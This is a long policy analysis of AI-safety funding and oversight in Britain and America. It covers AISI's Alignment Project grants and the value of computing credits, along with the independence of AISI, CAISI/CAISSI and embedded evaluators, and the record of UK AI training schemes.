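The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) made it easy to apply to its Alignment Project. Applicants first wrote up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on the planned results and timetable, and 200 on the budget, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*. AISI invited experts as well as people who were "just beginning to explore" the subject. It received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. AISI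 shortlisted 101 of them and gave each team one of its own researchers to help develop the idea into a full proposal. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then chose 60.

The 60 winning projects come from eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. If the whole £27 million went to these projects, the average grant was £450,000.

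In February the government said a second round would open in the summer of 2026, but it didn't. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, a similar programme in 2026 is now unlikely, though AISI expects to run other academic grants. The extra £120 million that AISI received in October could pay for another round. A researcher deciding whether to leave physics for alignment can't know whether there will be a grant to apply for next year. Dependable funding probably attracts more newcomers than a single large round.

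### What a 7.5% success rate shows

Sixty of about 800 applications won, a success rate of 7.5%. Supporters can fairly say this shows that people want the grants. It is weaker evidence of a severe shortage of money, because the success rate also depends on how easy it is to apply. An applicant could fill in the 1,200-word form in an afternoon, or have a chatbot draft it. Other funders face the same problem. UKRI reported in September 2026 that some of its schemes attract so many applications that few succeed, and it plans to limit demand for them.

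AISI also planned a quick first cut, telling applicants one week after the deadline whether they had made the shortlist. Reviewers can spot irrelevant proposals in a week, but they can't reliably rank 800 proposals. Many of the 700 or so rejected at this stage were probably not about alignment, but some may have been excellent.

The shortlist is a better guide than the full set of applications to how much more AISI could have spent on good proposals. AISI funded 60 of the 101 shortlisted proposals, or 59%. At the average grant, the other 41 would have cost about £18 million, compared with about £330 million for all 740 unsuccessful applications. Some of the 41 will have looked weaker once reviewers saw the full proposals, so £18 million is roughly the most AISI could have added without lowering its standard or reconsidering applications it had rejected before the shortlist.

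The best evidence of a funding shortage is that AISI funded more projects when it received more money. According to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, OpenAI said its contribution did not create a new selection process or influence the existing one, but allowed AISI to fund more projects that it had already vetted. (AISI's rules do let each backer score applications by its own criteria.) At £450,000 each, the original £15 million would have paid for about 33 projects. The other 27 or so apparently met the standard and would have gone unfunded.

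That shows a shortage of money in this programme, but the sceptics' question is about the whole field. A team that AISI turned down could have gone to a charity. Coefficient Giving, the largest of these, funded about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024, according to *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* in Transformer, a publication that Coefficient Giving mainly funds. The Alignment Project's first £15 million, worth about $20 million, was large compared with the alternatives, so rejected teams can't all have found replacement funding. But some of the project's backers already paid for alignment research. If Schmidt Sciences or Anthropic would have given the same sum to the same kind of work anyway, their share added only convenience.

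AISI scored proposals on whether they were relevant, feasible, innovative and likely to be used, and on whether the team could deliver, but not on whether the work would have gone ahead without a grant. AISI's smaller Challenge Fund does ask applicants to propose research that "would not otherwise occur", according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Grants*. Applicants can be expected to say that theirs wouldn't, but the requirement at least gives reviewers a reason to reject a team that already has the money.

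The payment rules may disadvantage the teams that need a grant most. AISI normally pays monthly in arrears, after the team has reported on its progress. A large university can cover salaries while it waits, but a new non-profit with two staff may not be able to. AISI will consider paying one instalment in advance in exceptional cases.

### Early results

It is too early to judge the research. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) generally recommended projects of 6 to 24 months, or 4 to 6 months if AISI paid directly. The longest projects that started after the February announcement will run into 2028.

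The three funded projects AISI gives as examples differ a lot in how much the grant probably added. In one, Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, economists who study how rules and information shape behaviour, will apply their methods to the control of AI systems. Neither needed to work on AI safety to have a successful career, so the grant may well have led to safety research that would not otherwise have happened.

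The second example is LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded to build an AI system that is safe by design. LawZero raised about $30 million from donors when it launched in 2025, so it would have pursued the same idea without AISI, perhaps more slowly. Bengio also sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board, which guides its research priorities.

In the third, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a way to make the outcome of AI training more predictable, which could help developers steer models away from bad behaviour. They will also test whether a related change makes training faster and models better. Some critics are wary of safety grants because of this overlap with capability research. A company might have paid for the second test.

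One of the first papers, *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), acknowledges grants from both the Alignment Project and Coefficient Giving, which makes it hard to credit the result to either funder. Alignment midtraining teaches a model how to behave after training has begun but before the final stage, when developers refine its answers. Both funders can truthfully list the paper as an achievement, so adding their lists together would count it twice. Without the Alignment Project's grant, Coefficient Giving might have paid the full cost, or the team might have run fewer experiments.

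OpenAI and Anthropic had also published research on midtraining earlier in 2026, so the topic may not have needed public money. But a company that uses a safety method has less reason than an outsider to look for cases where it fails, and other developers will trust a test more if the method's inventors didn't run it.

### Why credits are not cash

Several of the largest recent contributions are in computing. In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia pledged computing worth $250 million over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents (*CNA's Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research*). That is $50 million (about £37 million) a year, more than the Alignment Project's whole fund. Most of the computing will go to the wider research community, and some to projects led by Oxford, University College London and Imperial College London.

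Nvidia will pay British cloud companies that use its chips, but the companies and commercial terms have not yet been agreed. There is no output to assess yet. The purpose is also broader than safety research, as the University College London project explores new designs for open-source AI and Imperial's includes robotics. Some of the work will use Nvidia's own security software.

The AI Biosecurity Lab will depend even more on credits. OpenAI has promised £100 million in computing and model credits, and Anthropic up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support, according to a government description in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab*. Both companies will let the lab use powerful models that they don't offer to everyone. Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a British company that builds AI for biology, will contribute research and tools.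 The lab will be an independent non-profit. Its first tasks will be to detect outbreaks earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments, which will add little safety research even if the lab succeeds at both.

What researchers can do with a gift depends on its form.

| Form of support | Example | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | Alignment Project grants | Salaries, equipment and any kind of computing |
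| Cloud credits | Amazon's £5 million | Renting computers to train or run any model the team can obtain |
| Donated chip time | Nvidia's $50 million a year | Similar work on Nvidia's chips, at British cloud companies still to be chosen |
| Training credits | Thinking Machines Lab's grants | Adapting open models through the company's own service |
| Model credits | OpenAI's and Anthropic's pledges to the biosecurity lab | Giving questions and tasks to the company's own models |

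Thinking Machines Lab offers grants of up to $50,000 each in credits for research on models whose weights anyone can download (Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026)). Studying what happens inside a model requires its weights, so for that work these credits could be more useful than a much larger sum for querying a closed model.

Computing credits are as good as cash only up to the amount a team would have spent on computing anyway. Suppose two researchers cost £200,000 a year and use £50,000 of computing. If Amazon gives them £50,000 in credits, they can spend the saved cash on part of another salary. If it gives them £500,000, the first £50,000 is still as good as cash, but the rest is useful only if they can run much bigger experiments, and two people can design only so many. They might value the £500,000 in credits at only £150,000 in cash.

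A company that gives away credits for its own model sets the model's price, so it can decide how much use £100 million in credits will buy. That amount will change if the company changes its prices. Credits may also expire, and a team that has built its experiments around one supplier will find it expensive to switch when its credits run out.

Credits have some advantages over cash. They can't directly bid up researchers' pay, and they may come with access that a university couldn't buy, as in the biosecurity lab. Model credits are also becoming a partial substitute for staff. For *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, researchers used AI to help devise and run the experiments under their supervision. A team that can do this needs fewer assistants, so it can make good use of more credits than the example above allows, though it still needs people who know which experiments are worth running.

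### Programmes that began earlier

The American government's main attempt to supply computing is the National AI Research Resource, which the National Science Foundation (NSF) began as a pilot in January 2024. Federal agencies and companies contribute computing, data and software. At the start, Nvidia offered $30 million worth of technology and Microsoft offered $20 million in cloud credits. Research teams apply for time, and the NSF matches them with suppliers. The first 35 projects received access in May 2024, and by mid-2025 the NSF counted more than 400 teams.

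Safe and trustworthy AI was one of the pilot's early priorities, but those 400 teams cover every kind of AI research, including medicine and the environment. The count shows that academics want computing, but not how much safety research they did with it or how many would otherwise have rented the machines with other grants. The resource is most likely to make a difference for teams at small universities, which have the least computing of their own.

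The NSF has also funded safety research directly. In October 2023, its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme awarded $10.9 million for work on making machine-learning systems behave reliably. Coefficient Giving, a charity, helped to fund the programme. It added to public funding instead of cutting its own in response, although it may have taken the money from other safety grants. These awards are the oldest of the large ones described here, and some of the work should now be complete.

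ARIA, the British agency for high-risk research, has a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. It aims to produce mathematical guarantees that an AI system will stay within set limits, for example when it helps to run an electricity grid. The agency's *Funded projects* page lists teams working on formal verification (proving that software does what its designers specified) and on category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics. A company under pressure to release its next model has little reason to pay for category theory, so a grant here is less likely to replace private money. The work may never lead to anything useful, but ARIA exists to take such risks. The number of papers published after a few years will be a poor measure of whether the programme was worth funding.

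### What grants achieved in other fields

None of these programmes has a published comparison between teams that got funding and similar teams that didn't. Economists have made such comparisons in other fields. Because successful applicants were usually better to begin with, some studies compare applicants just above and just below the funding line, who are almost equally good. Others use changes in funding that had nothing to do with how promising the research was.

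The most discouraging result comes from medicine. In *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, Jacob and Lefgren (2011) studied applications for the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) standard research grant between 1980 and 2000. They compared scientists whose scores were just good enough with those who narrowly missed. Winning a grant, worth roughly $1.7 million, led to only about one extra publication over the next five years, an increase of 7%. They think this is because unsuccessful applicants found other funding and kept doing research.

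Comparing scientists who won NIH grants with those who narrowly missed them can make public money look less useful to science as a whole than it is. If a scientist who misses out gets a grant from a charity instead, the charity has less to give to somebody else. That person, who may never have applied to the NIH, does less research, and the comparison doesn't include that loss.

*Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) compares whole areas of research that received different amounts of money from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). NIH committees rank the applications they receive, and separate institutes, most of them devoted to particular diseases or organs, fund the best-ranked ones until their money runs out. Equally good proposals may therefore succeed in one year and fail in another because of the institute's budget or the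 other proposals its committee read. Some areas got more money than others for these accidental reasons. An extra $10 million of NIH funding led to about 2.7 more patents by drug and biotechnology companies, after allowing for any research that the companies cut in response.

Howell (2017), in *Financing Innovation*, found that small grants can have large effects on young companies. The US Department of Energy ranks the small firms that apply for its research grants and funds them in order until the budget runs out. A first grant of about $150,000 raised a firm's chance of later attracting venture capital from 10% to 19%, and increased its patents and revenue. Firms that were short of money gained most, apparently because they used the grant to build a prototype. Later grants of about $1 million did little to attract more investors. The grants are part of the federal small-business scheme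 that Wallsten had criticised for crowding out private money. Howell's comparison is more convincing than Wallsten's because it uses firms that officials had ranked almost equally, but it covers only one department.

A fourth study, *Cutting the Innovation Engine* (Babina, He and colleagues, 2023), followed researchers at 22 American universities whose narrow fields had sudden, large cuts in federal funding. Companies replaced some of the money. The researchers then published less and patented more, and private firms more often owned the patents. Public money therefore seems to make research more open as well as more plentiful, and openness matters a great deal for a safety method that every developer should be able to use.

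### How far these results apply to AI safety

Medical researchers in Jacob and Lefgren's data could turn to many other funders after a rejection. Safety researchers have fewer alternatives, and several of the most likely ones are already partners in the Alignment Project, so a public grant should add more research than it does in medicine. But since 2025, AI companies have been hiring safety staff and offering their own computing credits. A rejected applicant may now do safety research at a company, in which case the grant would have changed where the work happened and probably how much of it the public could read.

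Howell's result probably applies best to start-ups. The Alignment Project tries to attract venture capital to companies that sell alignment products, and a small grant could help one of them build a prototype to show investors. The result applies less well to research with no customers, such as work on whether a future model might deceive its makers, because a prototype doesn't help if nobody wants to buy the product.

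Patents are also a poor measure of safety research, because most useful results in the field are papers, tests or software that anyone may copy. Counting these results would treat them all as equal, though a good test for dangerous capabilities could be worth more than a hundred papers.

AI safety research can also go out of date faster than medical research. Medical grants can take a decade or more to lead to a new drug, but the drug is still useful when it arrives. A safety method designed for the models of 2026 may be obsolete by the time a two-year project ends. This favours small, quick grants for work on current models, and longer grants only for research that doesn't depend on how those models are built.

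### The comparison that would answer the question

AISI has the names, final scores and funding decisions for 101 shortlisted teams, which is most of what it needs to find out whether its grants produced more safety research. It could ask all of the teams, including the 41 it turned down, how many hours they have since spent on safety research, who paid for it, whom they hired and what those people had been doing before. If the 41 mostly returned to other subjects, AISI's money produced new safety research. If most of them found another funder, the next step would be to find out whether that funder had turned someone else away.

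AISI asks each winner for a final report and checks whether the team delivered what it promised. This is a sensible safeguard for public money, but it doesn't show whether the grant led to more research, since a team that would have done the work anyway would also pass.

With only 60 winners and 41 rejected teams, a comparison would be likely to detect only a large difference. If half the rejected teams were still doing safety research two years later, the share among winners would have to be nearly 30 percentage points higher. To detect a gap of 10 points, AISI would need about 390 teams in each group. It could get closer to that number by pooling several rounds and including the Challenge Fund, and other governments could use the same questions.

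A lottery would make the comparison fairer. Reviewers are good at spotting the best and worst proposals but much less good at ranking those in the middle, so a funder that can't pay for every deserving proposal can pick among them at random. The British Academy, which funds research in the humanities and social sciences, has awarded its small grants this way since 2022. AISI could do the same with the middle group in its next round. Any later difference between the teams that won and lost the lottery would be due to the money or to chance.

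AISI could use the same lottery to compare cash with computing credits by offering some winners cash and others credits of the same face value. To judge the results, it could ask safety researchers to rate each team's best work without knowing who had funded it, and ask developers which findings they had used. The NSF could start sooner because its safety awards date from 2023 and it has reviewers' ratings for the proposals it rejected in the same competition. It would only need to find out what the rejected applicants did next.

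## Whether publicly funded safety bodies stay independent

Supporters of public testing argue that only a state body can test every developer impartially. A company wants its own models to do well, and an auditor it hires wants to be hired again, but a civil servant earns the same whatever the result. Some critics reply that public testers can't risk offending developers, because AISI and CAISI can see an unreleased closed model only if its maker agrees. Other critics worry more about presidents and ministers, who control the budget, choose the director and may not want bad news about an industry they are promoting.

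CAISSI's mission raises concerns about its independence. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre is industry's "primary point of contact" in government and tests models under voluntary agreements for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or chemical weapons. It also represents American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation". The same small office therefore examines the companies and helps to protect them from foreign rules. The US Atomic Energy Commission had a similar dual role, promoting nuclear power and regulating its safety, and Congress abolished it in 1974 largely because the two jobs conflicted.

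### CAISSI's directors

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run the centre, which was still called CAISI. Burns lasted four days. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that the department had picked someone else while Burns was still onboarding. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times, gives a different but compatible account, in which the White House abruptly asked Burns to resign. Some officials attributed the request to the administration's feud with Anthropic.

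The replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the appointment had always been temporary. In a letter to the Commerce Secretary, Ro Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman from California, cited reports that the White House had ousted both directors and asked why. The evidence of an ousting is much stronger for Burns than for Fall. The department said in July that it expected to name a new director within weeks. In November the Associated Press found that the centre still had no permanent head and that the director of NIST was filling in.

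### What CAISSI publishes

In June, White House officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while they carried out a new executive order, according to Hindustan Times. They had already made the centre take down an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's xAI. The executive order set up a classified process for measuring how well models can hack, and let the director of the National Security Agency decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to the White House asking it to let the centre publish as much as possible.

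Some secrecy is sensible, because a detailed account of how a model broke into a system would help attackers. But customers and outside scientists can't check a classified result or tell whether officials acted on it.

The Associated Press went too far when it wrote in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. NIST's list of publications includes several later items: assessments of the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July, an entry on GLM-5.3, which came out in August, and a guide to handling incidents during training and testing, issued under the centre's new name. However, every model the centre has publicly assessed since June is Chinese. The only entries on the list that are clearly tests of American companies' models are two joint exercises with AISI from late 2024.

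This is partly because the Chinese developers let anyone download their models. For its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers without needing Z.ai's permission. It reached the American models through cloud services, and measured those models' full abilities on versions with some safeguards switched off, which the public can't use. A developer can refuse to supply such versions.

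The centre's report on GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, included American models only for comparison, but it showed that the strongest of them was much better at turning known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks. On ExploitBench, which tests this ability, GLM-5.2 scored 21%, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 41% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 57%.

The report also shows the value of an outside tester. Z.ai rated GLM-5.2's coding between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. But the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that the centre had written and kept private, so developers couldn't train on its questions. AISI tested GLM-5.2's hacking skills separately and placed it level with models about four months older, including Opus 4.6, which matches the American finding.

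Khanna's main complaint was that these reports leave out censorship. The administration's own AI Action Plan told the centre to publish, as appropriate, tests of Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points. The GLM-5.2 assessment covers general ability, hacking, the security of agents and safeguards against misuse, but has no section on censorship. Khanna asked for an explanation by 1 September.

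The government has been just as reluctant to explain how it uses test results. In August five Democratic senators asked it to explain publicly how it restricts access to advanced models, warning that a "black-box" process could push customers towards Chinese models, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. In September the administration reached an agreement with the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit that had sued for records, but it has since refused to hand over key documents about its voluntary testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

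### Working for the White House

CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reports that in October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, who was one of the officials behind the June order to stop publishing. The Associated Press (AP) later reported that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics told the AP that officials might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that closeness to the president could bring the centre prominence and perhaps money.

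The centre has had little influence where it is, which strengthens the case for moving it closer. This summer the government forced Anthropic to cut off foreign users from its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The centre seems to have tested the technology days earlier, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* concludes that its evaluations hardly affected the decision, which resulted from a struggle among presidential aides, cabinet members and business leaders. A White House official attributed the October plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

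But access to the president would make the centre more useful only if its staff could report unwelcome results without losing their jobs, and two directors have left within a few months. The extra money is also uncertain, because about a third of the centre's funding this year is a loan from the Technology Modernization Fund. A White House official chairs the fund's board.

### AISI's independence

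AISI has little more legal protection than CAISI. No statute sets out its role, so ministers can change its remit without a vote. They did this in February 2025, when they replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name and said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. AISI can't compel a developer to hand over a model, and its access depends on voluntary agreements, such as the non-binding memorandum that the government signed with OpenAI in July 2025.

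AISI's leaders are also close to the government. The chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and the interim director appointed in 2025 came from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, according to Transformer. Anyone who objects to CAISI staff reporting to the White House has reason to be uncomfortable with these ties too. But AISI has kept its freedom to publish. It publishes results under its own name, including comparisons of American and Chinese models on 70 hacking tasks, though it withholds details that could help attackers.

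Developers also credit Britain's AISI more often than its American counterpart, CAISI. Transformer points out that the safety documents OpenAI published for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published for Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by AISI and none found by CAISI. This is only moderate evidence that the British testers are better, since AISI has far more staff, the companies decide what goes into these documents, and some American findings may be classified.

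AISI takes money from companies, but mostly to fund research by others. OpenAI's contribution to the Alignment Project goes to outside teams, not to the staff who test OpenAI's models. AISI's reviewers choose the winners, but a company can also score applications by its own criteria, and could use that right to favour research that won't embarrass it. The AI Biosecurity Lab will depend far more on companies.

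AISI's reliance on developers for access to their models is probably a bigger threat to its independence than donations. A developer that disliked one report could give AISI less time with its next model, and outsiders might never find out.

### Assessors inside the companies

Since October, companies have let outside assessors work inside them. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access like an employee's and compared them with the examiners who work inside large banks. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which covers Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. All four study or test AI models, each within a scope agreed with the company.

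Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's four assessors publish independently, though the company can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Even a narrow redaction may remove the most important information, as METR found when it assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Delay can also make a report much less useful. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 59 days after GLM-5.2, so an assessor who had to wait two months to publish a report on GLM-5.2 would have published it after the model was out of date.

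The assessors also have different sources of funding. METR has long had a policy of taking no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access and computing credits. Goodfire is a commercial company, and Anthropic is one of its investors, so OpenAI has admitted an assessor that its main rival partly owns.

The comparison with bank examiners overstates AI evaluators' independence. Examiners work for a regulator, and a bank can't remove them, whereas AI companies can limit evaluators' access or do without them, as the Associated Press notes. Even bank examiners can become too deferential. After the 2008 financial crisis, a review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its supervisors had been reluctant to challenge the banks they worked in.

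The number of private auditors is about to grow. The companies that signed the White House accord promised "four layers of controls and audits", including audits by an external firm, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Reuters reported in December that they must hire the auditors by the end of the month. A company that hires its own auditor can also replace it. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights non-profit, asked the Associated Press what role government testing would play if the companies were choosing their own evaluators.

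### What sponsorship does to findings

Medicine has the most evidence on this because companies pay for many drug trials. In 2017, Andreas Lundh and colleagues reviewed studies of drugs and medical devices for the research network Cochrane. Industry-sponsored studies were 27% more likely than others to report that a product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable conclusion. They were no worse on standard measures of quality, so readers couldn't have detected the difference by checking for poor methods. Some of the gap may not reflect bias, since companies have good reason to test the products most likely to succeed. Some probably comes from comparing a drug with a weak competitor or not publishing bad results.

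Erick Turner and colleagues measured selective publication in 2008. They compared 74 antidepressant trials that companies had registered with the US Food and Drug Administration to what later appeared in journals. The regulator judged 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the other 36, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a way that made them look positive, and only three were published in line with the regulator's judgment. Without inventing any results, the companies could give doctors reading the journals the impression that 94% of the trials had succeeded, when the true figure was 51%.

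The evidence on AI is thinner, but the same thing can happen. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, found that Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models on Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking, before it released Llama 4. Even if all 27 had been equally good, the best score would have been about two standard errors too high by luck. OpenAI paid Epoch AI to develop FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, and had access to most of the problems and answers. Epoch AI's contract barred it from disclosing this until OpenAI announced a model that did well on the test. Nobody has shown that OpenAI misused the answers. Both cases concern scores for ability, though, and there is no good estimate of how often sponsorship changes the findings of AI safety research.

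### Safeguards the evidence supports

The best evidence for a remedy comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants, published in 2013. For about half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had others recheck some readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the legal limit, and the plants then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most, and AI auditors may be more honest to begin with. It still supports having AI companies pay into a common fund, with someone else choosing the auditor and paying them from it.

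The Great American AI Act, a draft bill in Congress, would have CAISSI license and oversee private auditors and would require leading companies to use one, according to Transformer. The companies wouldn't have to follow the auditor's recommendations. Assigning auditors at random and paying them from pooled fees would cost little and would remove most of their reason to please the companies they audit.

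Turner's results support firm publication rights. A contract could give the company 30 days to request cuts on stated grounds, such as security, and let an outside referee settle disputes. The published report should include a note of how much the company removed.

Testers should also announce tests before they know the results. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin found in 2015 that, among large heart-disease trials backed by a US government institute, 17 of 30 showed a significant benefit before 2000, but only 2 of 25 did after that year, when researchers had to register their planned outcomes in advance. They couldn't prove that registration caused the fall, but public funding alone evidently didn't stop researchers from finding what they hoped to find. CAISSI could publish a list of the models it has tested, with dates, even when the results are classified. Readers could then compare the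 list with the published assessments and see if those covered only foreign companies.

Fixed terms would protect directors from being dismissed for reporting bad news, but American law makes them hard to enforce. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that the president could fire the head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau at will, although Congress had set a five-year term. A fixed term at CAISI might therefore only make a dismissal more embarrassing. Writing the centre's duties into law, as the House committee's AI Security and Innovation Act would do, would protect it more reliably, and the law could include a duty to publish. Britain has a stronger model in the Office for Budget Responsibility, which checks the government's economic forecasts. The Chancellor needs the consent of a committee of MPs to dismiss its leaders, and Parliament could give AISI's director the same protection.

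None of this would help if developers could refuse testers access, so the strongest safeguard is probably a legal right to test models before release. Amodei's proposed law would require independent testing.

Governments can also test models together. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting cyberattacks. It appeared in July, a month after the White House told CAISI to stop publishing. If one government suppresses a finding, the other may still be free to publish it. But the two institutes could do this for Kimi K3 partly because its developer was about to make the model freely available. For a closed model from OpenAI or Anthropic, both would need the same company's permission.

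## Whether short training schemes reach workers and raise their earnings

A training scheme for workers who use AI can fail because too few people sign up, because those who do would have trained anyway, or because the training doesn't raise their pay. British programmes have good records of who signs up. Most of the reliable evidence on pay comes from the United States, where researchers have run randomised trials of job training for decades, although hardly any of these trials concern AI.

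### The Flexible AI Upskilling Fund

In March 2024 DSIT set aside £7.4 million to help 2,000 small and medium-sized firms train about 4,300 employees in AI. The fund paid up to half the cost of a course. By the time it closed a year later, it had paid out about 5% of the money.

| | Plan | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that applied | 4,000 | 553 |
| Firms approved | 2,000 | 327 |
| Firms that claimed a grant | 2,000 | 181 |
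| Grants paid | £7.4 million | £381,096 |

The target of 4,000 came from an estimate that about 1% of eligible firms would apply. DSIT counts 568,000 small and medium-sized firms in professional and business services, so about one in a thousand applied. The average grant was £2,100. The department budgeted £150,000 to evaluate the fund, equal to 39% of what it paid to firms.

The low turnout also ended the planned randomised trial, which the Treasury had made a condition of the money. A trial that gave grants to 2,000 firms and refused them to another 2,000 would usually detect an effect of about 9% of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely firms differ from one another. With only 553 applicants split into two groups, the effect would have to be about 24% of a standard deviation to be detected as reliably. Because only 55% of approved firms claimed their grants, the effect on the firms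 that did the training would have to be nearly twice that. A course lasting a few days is very unlikely to change a firm's productivity so much.

Only 16 of the 241 firms that registered an interest applied, partly because some thought they already had. Some of the smallest firms lacked the time to apply or the money for their half of the cost, and others thought the grant too small to justify the paperwork. The median application was for £3,097. Training providers needed government accreditation, which ruled out some of the newest courses.

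DSIT also lost firms after approving them. It had planned to close applications after about a month because it assumed firms would need a full year to buy and finish their training. But many firms already knew which course they wanted, and it usually lasted a week at most. When few applied, DSIT kept applications open until August, and some early applicants waited until October for an agreement. By then some courses were no longer available, and some firms had paid for the training themselves or no longer needed it. This helps explain why 146 approved firms never claimed.

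### Who got the grants

Ipsos, which carried out the evaluation, concluded that the fund had reached many firms already committed to training their staff in AI. Of the approved firms that answered its survey, 44% had invested in such training in the previous year. Among the employees chosen for the new courses, 64% had received AI training elsewhere in the same period, and about half used AI every day. Some firms said they would have bought the course without a grant, and some rejected applicants paid for it themselves.

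This is the crowding out that sceptics of subsidies expect, but Ipsos doesn't estimate how common it was. If half of the 181 firms would have paid in full without the grant, the state spent £4,200 for each firm that trained because of it, excluding the cost of running the scheme.

Match funding may have made the problem worse. Firms that can't pay their half of the cost drop out, leaving those most able to pay all of it. When Ipsos asked approved firms why they had applied, 89% said they wanted better access to AI training for their staff, and only 41% said they wanted extra money for it. In interviews, successful applicants said money wasn't their main obstacle, but it was for some small firms that never applied.

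The survey probably makes the fund look more successful than it was. Only 73 firms answered it, and 95% of them intended to claim their grant, whereas 55% of all approved firms claimed theirs.

DSIT planned a further phase of the evaluation to measure the fund's impact. Researchers would link the firms' records to official data on output and productivity, and check whether trained employees' pay rose faster. By the end of May 2026, DSIT had published findings only on how the fund ran and on the firms' circumstances at the start. Evaluation funding runs to 2027. Because there are so few firms and no randomly chosen comparison group, researchers will struggle to separate the effect of a week's course from other influences on the firms in the same years.

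### What counts as a completed course

AI Skills Boost, the British programme of mostly short online courses, appears to have far more participants. Companies had reported 1.7 million completed courses by June 2026. If a different worker completed each course, the programme would be roughly on course to train 10 million people by the end of 2030. If the average participant completed three, it would have trained fewer than 600,000 so far. According to DSIT, the count also includes One Big Thing, the government's annual training for civil servants.

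In May 2026 an MP asked how the department tracked the number of people who had taken courses. In a reply published by UK Parliament, the minister gave the number of people registered on the government's website and the number of courses completed, but did not explain the tracking method or say how many people had been trained.

Such counts can mislead badly, as an earlier British scheme shows. In April 2020, soon after the first Covid-19 lockdown began, the Department for Education launched the skills toolkit, a web page linking to free digital and numeracy courses from Amazon, Microsoft, the Open University and others. It cost £798,700 to develop and £325,700 to promote, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Skills Toolkit* (2020). The education secretary, Gavin Williamson, spoke of its "transformational impact" on people on furlough.

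The trade newspaper FE Week then found that some "registrations" were only visits to a web page, possibly from abroad, and that some people had "completed" a course by looking at a resource for three minutes. Billy Camden's *DfE admits official Skills Toolkit completion data may just be starts* reports that the department conceded in March 2021 that a completion might mean only that someone had opened the material. Ministers had also twice used unpublished toolkit figures to answer questions in Parliament, and the department later revised one of the figures, according to the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Use of unpublished data during Parliamentary Questions* (2021).

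The department's last published figures, for May 2022, were about 256,200 registrations and 51,700 completions. Even if every completion was genuine, each cost about £22, for courses that the suppliers already offered free. Camden reported in *Skills toolkit platform launched in lockdown is under review* that the department then stopped publishing figures because some providers hadn't sent complete data, and put the platform under review. The platform later closed. Patel blames its poor reputation on two years of unreliable data, but that doesn't establish why the department shut it.

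AI Skills Boost improves on the toolkit in one respect, in that Skills England checks the content of courses that lead to a badge. But the companies still report their own completions, and outsiders cannot see what each company counts as a completion.

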